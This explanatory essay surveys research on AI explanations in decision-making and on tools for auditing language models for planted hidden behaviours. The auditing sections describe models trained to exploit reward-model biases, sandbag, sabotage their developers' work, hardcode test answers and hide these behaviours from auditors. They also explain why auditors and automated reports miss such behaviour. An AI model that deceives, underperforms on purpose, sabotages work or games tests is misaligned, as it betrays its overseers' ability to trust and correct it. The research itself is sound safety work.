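### Fluent explanations and displayed probabilities

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did report them separately, and the best display depended on the task. One experiment used visual puzzles, in which students picked which of eight pictures completed a pattern, and another used LSAT questions. Twenty students used each display and answered ten questions. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

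| Task and display | Right advice followed | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: AI's answer and written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: AI's answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: AI's answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT: AI's answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
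| LSAT: AI's answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, students recovered from the AI's errors more than twice as often with probabilities as with fluent explanations. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper's first version, "The Persuasion Paradox," argued that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. The researchers revised the paper under a new title in August 2026, and the revised version reports that recovery did not differ significantly across the four puzzle displays (p = .055).

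The two recovery rates are 13 out of 80 and 30 out of 80, with 20 people in each group. That is too little evidence to establish a difference or to conclude that the displays are equally good. A more serious problem is that the groups saw answers from different models. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, and the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles. The researchers chose puzzles separately for each group to get the right number of errors, so one group's wrong answers may have been more tempting.

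The display also gave a probability for each of the eight options, so students could see both that the AI might be wrong and which option it rated second. Students could have used these probabilities better. Cohen and colleagues tested a rule that accepted the AI's answer if its probability was more than 10 percentage points above the runner-up's, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Applied to the same students' answers, the rule scored 69.5%, compared with the students' own 60.5%.

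In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing a heatmap or written explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% to 48.8%. Their confidence rose only at the last step, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues likewise found that explanations made people reviewing risky cases more confident but not more accurate.

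On the LSAT, the AI's explanations were clearly the best display, and students who saw them scored higher than the AI's own 60%. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't strictly establish that these students and the AI did better together than either would have alone. They probably did, though, since students who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%. Even with the best display, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

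Probabilities did not help on the LSAT, perhaps because ChatGPT-5, the model used there, often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. A probability is a good guide only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, miscalibrated scores improved accuracy by only about 2 points, as people accepted wrong advice when the stated confidence was high and rejected right advice when it was low. By contrast, *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that confidence displays helped people follow right advice more and wrong advice less, while explanations made little difference.

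### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations may have worked better on the LSAT because students could check them. A student told that an argument rests on confusing correlation with causation can reread the argument. A verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check because the reader has to translate it back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues consider this one of several possible reasons, since the model and the quality of the explanations also differed between the tasks.

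Fok and Weld argue that explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let users verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the user has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws a path, the user can check whether it crosses a wall. Checking a path takes far less work than finding one, and the user has to solve the maze only when the AI's path fails.

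Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat the user's decision to check as a weighing of costs and benefits. In a simple version, let $s$ be the effort of solving the problem afresh, $v$ the effort of checking the answer, $q$ the chance that the advice is wrong and $L$ the loss from a wrong decision. Measure all but $q$ in minutes, and assume that checking always reveals an error, after which the user solves the problem. The expected costs of the three strategies are

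$$C_{\text{follow}} = qL, \qquad C_{\text{solve}} = s, \qquad C_{\text{check}} = v + qs$$

If $q$ is 0.2, $s$ is 10 and $L$ is 30, following the advice blindly loses 6 minutes on average, and solving the problem alone takes 10. If the explanation takes 9 minutes to check, the average for checking is 11 minutes, including the time to solve the problem when the advice is wrong, so the user does best to follow the advice blindly. If the explanation takes 1 minute to check, that average falls to 3 minutes and checking is best. If the stakes are higher and $L$ is 60, following the advice blindly loses 12 minutes on average, so a user with the slow explanation should solve the problem alone.

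Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments, in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in harder mazes, where checking saved more work, but not in easy ones. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also relied less on wrong advice when they earned more for a correct answer.

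Fok and Weld found a similar pattern in 29 tasks from published studies. They judged that the explanations in five of them let people verify the model's advice, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 did not show it, and three showed it even without explanations. This is weaker evidence than the maze experiments, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published. One of the five, a quiz game, also appears to be a study that Bansal and colleagues had earlier listed as lacking complementary performance.

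The same type of explanation can let people check a model's answer in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to check the answer. Highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to check whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to condemn the film. An explanation can also confirm an answer without being able to refute it. If a model says that a maze has a way out, a valid path proves it, but a path that crosses a wall shows only that the explanation is wrong, because the maze may still have another way out.

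On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A valid path through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, even if the model didn't use that path to reach its answer. But a SHAP chart might accurately describe why a model flagged a payment and still leave an analyst unable to tell whether the payment is fraudulent. Most interpretability interfaces describe a model's internal process, so they are poorly suited to this task unless that process contains a mistake the user can recognise.

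### Cases that test the argument

If a model diagnoses lung cancer but its heatmap highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, even without being able to verify it. In the study of plates of food, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. The photographs of supposedly similar plates revealed this error, although they did not show how much fat the churros contained.

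Fok and Weld accept that explanations can reveal errors in this way but think that doing so rarely produces complementary performance. A model's reasoning is often believable even when its answer is wrong, and can be bad when the answer is right. A user who correctly rejects the advice still has to solve the problem. The results with photographs fit this view, since the photographs helped people when the advice was wrong, but the human-AI team did no better than the AI alone.

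Detecting deceptive text may be a better counterexample. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed a study in which all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions, although highlighted words can't prove that a text is deceptive. The paper proposes testing instead whether an explanation gives people information about the right answer that they didn't already have. It found that the explanations for Bansal and colleagues' reviews gave people little such information. Fok and Weld could reply that models are usually much better than people at detecting deception, so explanations may help merely by making people agree with the model more often. Their claim is about complementary performance, which a team can fail to reach even if it improves a great deal.

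The LSAT results are harder for Fok and Weld to explain. They had classified written explanations of logic questions as ones that don't let people verify the answer, but ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students both follow right advice and recover from errors. The LSAT researchers had asked the model for one or two sentences on every answer option, which may have made the options easier to compare. Fok and Weld also predict that comparisons help. If someone wants to know which of three exits is nearest, they expect that showing a path to one exit would be little use, but showing the shortest paths to all three would be enough.

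Researchers can measure how checkable an explanation is before they test whether it helps. If they called it checkable only after seeing that it helped, their argument would be circular. They can measure how long people take to check an answer with the explanation, how often they check it correctly, and how long they take to solve the problem from scratch. The main experiment can then test whether the explanations that save the most effort also improve decisions.

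Most participants in these experiments were crowdworkers and students working for small payments. The 2026 meta-analysis found that crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other people. Doctors and judges have more to lose from a wrong decision, so they should be more willing to check the model's advice. But some of their decisions depend on future events that no explanation can verify in advance, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. For these decisions, a calibrated probability may be the most useful thing to display.

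## Helping an auditor find a hidden behaviour

An auditor often starts without a particular question, unlike someone who is predicting a model's behaviour or deciding whether to follow its advice. The model might flatter its users, favour one country's interests or misbehave only with certain people, or there might be nothing wrong with it. Auditors can usually test a specific suspicion by writing prompts, but it is much harder to work out what to suspect.

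An auditor who simply talks to the model may never see the problem. If a behaviour appears in a share $r$ of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ conversations is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If a hidden behaviour appears in one conversation in 500, an auditor who runs 50 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. An auditor who does see it must still recognise it as part of a pattern instead of dismissing it as a one-off mistake. An interface could help the auditor find evidence that ordinary conversation would miss, or interpret that evidence.

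To measure uplift on this task, researchers plant a behaviour, so that they know the right answer, and count how often auditors find it with and without an interface. (Karvonen and colleagues warn that tools which help with planted behaviours may not help with natural ones.)

### Unknown faults in image models

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images. The researchers built models with similar faults by adding a tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as defective if adding the same signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it moved fewer than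 10%.

When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps of a defective model usually highlighted it. But the heatmaps of models without the defect often did too, so the engineer could have rejected a model that ignored the tag. The heatmaps were much less reliable at revealing the blurred background, even for someone looking for it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants that the model might rely on spurious signals. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw a heatmap, the training images that had most influenced the model, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much an output depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. The table gives the median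 ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores tended to reject the defective model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning. That is slightly harsh, since heatmaps and concept scores lowered the median rating of the defective model from 4 to 3. But a 3 is neutral and gives an engineer little reason to look for a hospital tag. TCAV also needs someone to choose the concept in advance, which an auditor can't do without already suspecting it.

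### Planted triggers and rival tools

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared a larger set of tools on one search task. They planted 12 triggers in an image classifier, each of which caused a particular wrong label. For example, the classifier often labelled a photograph containing a fork as a cicada, and it labelled almost any image with a small smiley face added as a bullfrog.

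They first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a trigger. Most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did. Even a perfect heatmap would have been of limited use, because an auditor rarely has an image with the trigger in it.

The other nine tools don't need such an image. Most construct pictures that push the classifier towards the wrong label, in the hope that the pictures will resemble the trigger. A thousand people took part, 100 for each tool and 100 who saw the output of all nine. They tried to pick each trigger out of eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%.

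No single tool got people above 50% on average. People who saw all nine did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. Different tools worked on different triggers, and it was hard to predict which would work, so Casper and colleagues recommend using a set of tools rather than searching for the best one. None of the tools reliably revealed triggers that changed the style of a whole image, such as giving it the texture of jellybeans. Pictures of what activated the network's internal neurons helped less than pictures of what activated the output for the wrong label. The researchers suggest that a network uses several neurons together to recognise a trigger, and that pictures of single neurons add distractions.

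This task was easier than a real audit because the right answer was always among the eight options and the researchers had already aimed each tool at the affected label. An auditor would have to find that label among 1,000 before using most of these tools.

### Auditing games with people

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors investigate the model without knowing what the behaviour is or having a list of options to choose from. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model secretly tried to get high scores from the reward model, the program that grades a language model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors discovered this.

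The game showed that people can find a hidden objective, but four results are too few to rank the tools they used. A team might have succeeded because of its tools, its skill or a lucky early guess. The same people can't play again with different tools, because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that auditors differ in skill, and that recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is nearly impossible.

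In a second game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to work out which of five language models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team classified one model correctly after 160 person-hours, and two after 80 more hours with additional methods, still fewer than coin flips would get on average. The model builders had given the three harmless models odd habits, and in the first phase the auditors wrongly flagged all three. The game could reveal these false alarms only because it included models that weren't underperforming on purpose.

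Researchers can repeat an audit with AI auditors, because they can start any number of them from the same point. Anthropic gave the Marks model to an AI auditor, which found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. The auditor tended to fixate on its early ideas, but when the researchers ran many auditors in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to these successes. The researchers had used this auditing game while developing the auditor, so the rates may be higher than on a new model.

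### AuditBench

One target model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 of them. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in specific situations, such as expressing scepticism about AI regulation when a user mentions a specific law, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

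The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents describing tests that had found the behaviour in the model. Many of the resulting models confessed to the behaviour, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The milder method gave the model examples of replies that revealed nothing. The stronger method, KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions gives 56 models.

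Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this second stage, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and conversation-trained models on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 conditions it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each target in each condition, for a total of 896 runs per condition.

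| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Best tool that generates varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Two other tools that generate varied prompts | 53.2% and 51.6% |
| The same three prompting methods without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The largest gain came from a change to the interface. Three prompting methods did not help when the auditor had to write every input itself, but they raised success by roughly 17 to 23 points when a second language model wrote a varied batch of inputs and returned all the target's replies at once. Part of this gain may come from extra computation, because each call could return up to 100 replies that did not count towards the auditor's 25,000-token limit.

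The scoring was lenient, since a real auditor with ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would still have a lot of work to do. All 56 models also had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms of the kind that misled Taylor and colleagues' team. An auditor might sometimes succeed by listing ten common faults without examining the model. It could do this in every condition, so such guessing affects the absolute success rates more than the comparisons between tools.

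### Easy and difficult targets

Five of the tools read or altered the target's internals: SAEs, a logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
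| Conversations | Milder | +0.9 points (33.5% to 34.4%) |
| Documents | KTO | -3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | -3.8 points |

The four changes average almost exactly zero, because honesty steering did badly enough to cancel out a small benefit from the other four tools. Those four average about 3 points above chat over all the models, and about 11 points above it on the easiest group. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering did best, while SAEs and the logit lens added little on any group.

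The best prompting tool's success rate also depended heavily on the training method. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. The tool has the target continue a piece of text, which suits a model that learned its behaviour from documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the conversation-trained models. Chat alone reached 33.5% on the easier half of the conversation-trained models. On the hardest group (conversations and KTO), no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

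An auditor examining a new model won't know which group it most resembles, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. If they had tested the tools on only the easiest group, reading a model's internals would have looked like a fairly dependable way to improve an audit.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an auditor on models with planted medical biases. The auditor's success without internal tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often each model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Internal tools therefore have the most room to help when a model acts on a bias without mentioning it.

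An audit can also fail because the target hardly shows its behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than Llama. Seven passed, meaning that they showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. The success rates above come from the Llama versions, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama in Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests.

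### Two behaviours that chat rarely revealed

The averages hide large effects on particular behaviours. One model, from the easiest group, was sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. The SAE tool listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy until it became clear.

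But the auditor found it more often with other tools than with SAEs. Activation oracles led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the prompting tools in 15. The improvement from 1 success with chat to 8 with SAEs is too large to be explained by chance, while the gap between 8 and 14 is only borderline significant with so few runs. Comparing SAEs only with chat would have shown a large improvement but missed the better options.

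Chat rarely revealed that one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and none of the internal tools helped. A prompting tool that made the target write users' messages revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained version and 14 of 16 on a conversation-trained one. Some of the imaginary users mentioned working at Anthropic, so the auditor tested how the model treated people from different companies.

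The internal tools may have failed here because of the prompts they were run on. The SAE, lens and oracle tools each gave the auditor a fixed report on 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, the model may never have activated whatever controls the behaviour. The auditor could not choose other prompts or put its own questions to the oracle, so the results apply only to these fixed reports.

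The poor result for honesty steering also depended on how the researchers had built the tool. The original adds a vector computed from one pair of honest and dishonest replies, then shows the auditor the normal and steered replies together. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new version that uses different examples and applies the vector differently. With the new version, the auditor found the behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs on the document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% with the original and 42% to 44% without steering. (The figures for the original and for no steering differ a little from those in the current version of *AuditBench*, but by much less than the gain.) The new version performs as well as the best prompting tool on these models, but nobody has shown the same gain on conversation-trained ones.

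### Why good evidence may not help

While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each one without an auditor. They ran the tool on the target and asked a language model whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the auditor. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

The first is that auditors don't use the tool enough. The plain version provides information only when the auditor decides to call it, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the plain prompting tools, the auditor never did. On document-trained models whose behaviours the automated version reliably exposed, the auditor with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs.

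A second cause is that misleading output draws the auditor away from better methods. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time investigating them. The summaries of test conversations had a similar effect. They came from Petri, an automated tool whose standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Auditors who read them asked the target about a third as many questions as auditors with only chat, and half of these auditors used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself.

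A tool can therefore do harm even if it also finds things that chat misses. Let $c$ be the success rate with chat alone, $g$ the share of failures that the tool turns into successes, and $\ell$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

$$\text{uplift} = (1-c)\,g - c\,\ell$$

If the success rate without a tool, $c$, is 35.5%, a tool that turns 20% of failures into successes but 40% of successes into failures lowers the overall rate by about 1 percentage point. The Petri summaries had similarly mixed effects. They raised detection of a model that deferred to users from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but lowered detection of one that cared strongly about animal welfare from 60 to 37. An auditor could avoid much of the loss by chatting with the model before reading the summaries.

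The third cause is that auditors see relevant evidence but don't work out what it means. One target wrote code that passed the tests for an impossible problem by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE tool showed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which someone who knew about the hardcoding would recognise as relevant. The auditor gave the model generic puzzles and coding questions, but never tested whether it cheated. Similarly, the Petri summaries directly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the auditor took this for flattery.

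This last problem makes tests without an auditor misleading. A judge who knows the hidden behaviour only has to recognise a match, whereas an auditor has to infer it from a long list of possible clues. Such tests can still rule out tools whose output lacks the necessary evidence.

The gap can also arise when an AI auditor summarises its own findings. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran an automated auditor on five versions of a Claude model, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. The auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. Its summaries of individual conversations had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, including statements of intent, but it omitted these examples when it combined thousands of conversations into one report.

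A researcher who did not know which models were which classified all five correctly within two hours, largely by reading the conversations scored as most suspicious. The automated report was based on the same evidence, but averaging removed rare examples that sorting by suspicion kept. Only one researcher did this, and the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did.

### An audit with natural language autoencoders

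Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the kind of model that Marks and colleagues had used. Its makers had trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases without revealing why.

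An auditor can notice the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, just by chatting with it. The model had learned that these habits exploited documented biases in reward models, and the auditor had to find this common cause to succeed in the test. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had not learned about the original game. AI auditors can repeat a game any number of times, but a newer model may have learned the answer during training.

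In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the target's training data found the cause in 12% to 15% of runs with NLAs and in under 3% without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to show one of its habits, then read descriptions of the model's activations during the reply. Some of these described the habit as an instance of "known reward model biases".

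SAEs did not help in this test, although interpretability tools had been key in Anthropic's earlier work with AI auditors. The difference is likely due to the SAEs' training data. The earlier SAEs helped only when their training data included the invented documents. An SAE trained on generic data can have a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connects all the habits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both their SAE and their NLA on generic data, which is closer to the position of an auditor who doesn't know where a fault came from.

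However, the NLA had one advantage: it started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictitious study. Some of its descriptions might draw on this knowledge and add details that were not in the activation. That makes little difference to an auditor who only needs a lead, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence about what the target was computing at that moment. The choice of layer also mattered, as descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

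The researchers also changed the grading rules, because the earlier rules gave too little credit to auditors who found the cause in the model's internals instead of its training data. The change is reasonable for a test in which auditors can't see the training data, but it could favour NLAs. To limit grader bias, two researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rules until the automated grader agreed with them, and then made no further changes.

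When the auditor could search training data, how much NLAs helped depended on which data it had. With only the earlier training data, which included the invented documents, the auditor often searched for "reward model" and found them almost at once. NLAs then added nothing and were almost a distraction. When the auditor also had the later training data, it mostly searched there because it expected the fault to come from that stage. It did worse than with less data, and NLAs improved its results. Where NLAs helped, they helped the auditor connect the odd habits to a cause, but they did not significantly increase the number of habits it found in any of these tests.

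Even with an NLA, a single run without training data failed at least 85% of the time. Several runs would give a better chance of success, but someone would then have to pick out the right report from many wrong ones.

### Better reconstruction and better audits

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether training an NLA for longer, which improves how well it reconstructs activations, also makes its descriptions more useful for audits. The tests use Qwen3-8B and tasks with known answers.

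Some tasks involved facts about a text that Qwen could not reliably state, such as when its author lived or what their native language was. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. The descriptions brought out knowledge that ordinary questions did not. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone. An auditor that strong would therefore learn little from the descriptions on these tasks, even though they could help a weaker one.

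Performance on every task rose steeply in the first 100 training steps. After that, the NLAs got better at revealing a secret word but worse at revealing a book's historical period or the method behind a maths answer, even as they continued to reconstruct activations more accurately. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces useful information with details that help reconstruction more, such as quotations from the text. Lower reconstruction error is therefore not a safe reason to choose one NLA over another for an audit.

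Neither longer training nor any of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements helped much on one task, judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. This requires knowing what the model would have done without the hint. They suggest, as Karvonen and colleagues did after their null result, that activations may contain little information about such questions.

They also tried to reduce the work of reading long transcripts by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing each average once. This made a secret word harder to find, because it showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply and the averaging diluted it. Made-up facts became easier to find, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invented passage. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of behaviour to expect can't tell which length is right and would have to try several.

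## Whether results from planted behaviours and AI auditors carry over

Most experiments on auditing tools use planted behaviours, and many use AI auditors. A developer choosing a tool is usually in a different position, with a model whose faults nobody planted and perhaps a person doing the audit. Applying the experiments to that case takes two inferences. One goes from planted behaviours to natural ones:

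1. The tool helps auditors find planted behaviours.
2. Planted behaviours leave the same kinds of traces inside a model as natural ones.
3. So the tool will help auditors find natural behaviours.

The other goes from AI auditors to people:

1. The tool helps an AI auditor.
2. AI auditors use tools in the same way as people.
3. So the tool will help people.

Experiments like AuditBench support the first premise of each argument but don't test the second, that the results carry over to practice. The second premise needn't be exactly true for someone choosing between two tools. They only need the better tool to stay better, even if both help less than they did in the experiments.

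### The traces that narrow training leaves

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by narrow training, which means training a finished model a little further on data about one subject. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this leaves unusually obvious traces. They ran each model, before and after the narrow training, on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. For each of the first five tokens $j$, they averaged the difference between the two activations at the middle layer:

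$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{after}}_{j,n} - h^{\text{before}}_{j,n}\big)$$

This average revealed the subject of the training, though it should have revealed little if the training had changed the model only where the behaviour was relevant. When the researchers translated the average into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words at the most revealing position were relevant to the planted training. When they used it as a steering vector, one model that had been trained to love cats answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a line about coffee for cat lovers.

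The researchers gave this information to an AI auditor built on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 models with planted behaviours. With up to five prompts per model, the auditor identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. Without any prompts, it identified the subject for 82%. An auditor with 50 prompts but no information about activations did so for only 39%.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can reduce its errors by favouring cakes in every context. To test this, they replaced the activation's component along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's value. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the planted training data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if this bias were overfitting.

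Ordinary chat training, which covers a huge range of subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. The researchers could still read the planted subject when they compared a planted model with its ancestor from before chat training, even though that difference also included the effects of chat training.

Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakened the traces, and even one part web text to ten parts planted documents made a substantial difference. At equal parts, the auditors' average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower, where 2 is the grade for naming the subject. But the mixing also made the models learn the planted facts less well, especially one small Llama model, so some of the drop may reflect a weaker behaviour.

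These traces may explain why activation tools do well in auditing games but did not improve results on natural behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted behaviour often appears as a concept that is absent from the prompt. To find a model's secret word, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that are active at the start of the model's reply but haven't been mentioned in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is more often something in the prompt, so no active concept stands out.

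This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of experiment also involve different tasks. In auditing games, auditors try to identify the behaviour, while Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an edit would change it. A cleaner comparison would use the same behaviour and task, and vary only how the model learned the behaviour.

### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues made that comparison in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They planted three harmless behaviours in two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. One behaviour was a set of eight false beliefs about baking, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F. The others were a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

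They used seven training methods. Six of them taught the behaviour with one of three kinds of data, either alone or mixed equally with unrelated data. The three kinds were conversations and invented documents, as in AuditBench, and preference pairs, each containing two replies to a prompt with one marked as better. In the seventh, the integrated method, the researchers repeated a stage of OLMo's original training after changing or adding preference pairs that made up less than 2.5% of the data. Gemma's training data isn't public, so they gave Gemma an extra stage with the OLMo data. The integrated method was meant to resemble the way a model might pick up a habit by accident.

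The researchers made 42 models, one for each combination of three behaviours, seven methods and two base models. They made another 14 by repeating the OLMo cake models with the training data in a different order, and five by repeating submarine models with newly generated data, for a total of 61. They also made 96 distilled models, or students, by training one base model on replies from a planted version of the other, the teacher. Some of these teachers had only been instructed to show the behaviour.

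A model that shows its behaviour more often may be easier to audit for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the amount and speed of training until the versions of each behaviour appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. Nearly all the versions in the main results were within six percentage points of the integrated one. The match was close for submarines, which appeared in 75% to 81% of OLMo's replies, but looser for Italian food, which appeared in 9% to 15%. An AI investigator that saw only ordinary replies could rarely guess the behaviour, except in OLMo submarine models trained on documents. The researchers left all document-trained submarine models out of the main results.

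They tested four tools, mostly on the difference between a planted model and its ancestor, and used prompts unrelated to the behaviour.

| Tool | Measure | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | How often an AI investigator identifies the behaviour from the oracle's descriptions | 0% to 100% |
| Steering | How close the investigator's guess is after it reads steered and normal replies | 1 to 5 |
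| Logit lens and Jacobian lens | Total probability of relevant words among the lens's top 100 | 0 to 1 |

The lens scores come from a judge that is given the behaviour in advance, so they can show that evidence of the behaviour is present but not that an auditor would recognise it.

### How far the scores moved

The scores varied enormously with the training method. The table shows the logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models.

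| How the model learned the behaviour | Replies mentioning submarines | Lens score, last layer | Lens score, layer before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated method | 80.5% | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 0.208 | 0.101 |
| Conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 | 0.008 |
| Conversations alone | 75.2% | 0.687 | 0.003 |

At the last layer, the highest score is about 20 times the lowest, and the model that mentioned submarines most often has the lowest score. One layer earlier, the model trained on conversations alone drops from the highest score to the lowest. A researcher who had used only one training method and one layer could have concluded that the lens works very well or that it barely works, depending on which they chose.

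With activation oracles, the investigator was right 41.1% of the time on the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time on students of such models. It was right 5.6% of the time on students whose teachers had learned from preference pairs. Models trained by the integrated method were also hard to interpret, with the lowest or second-lowest oracle and steering scores for almost every behaviour and base model.

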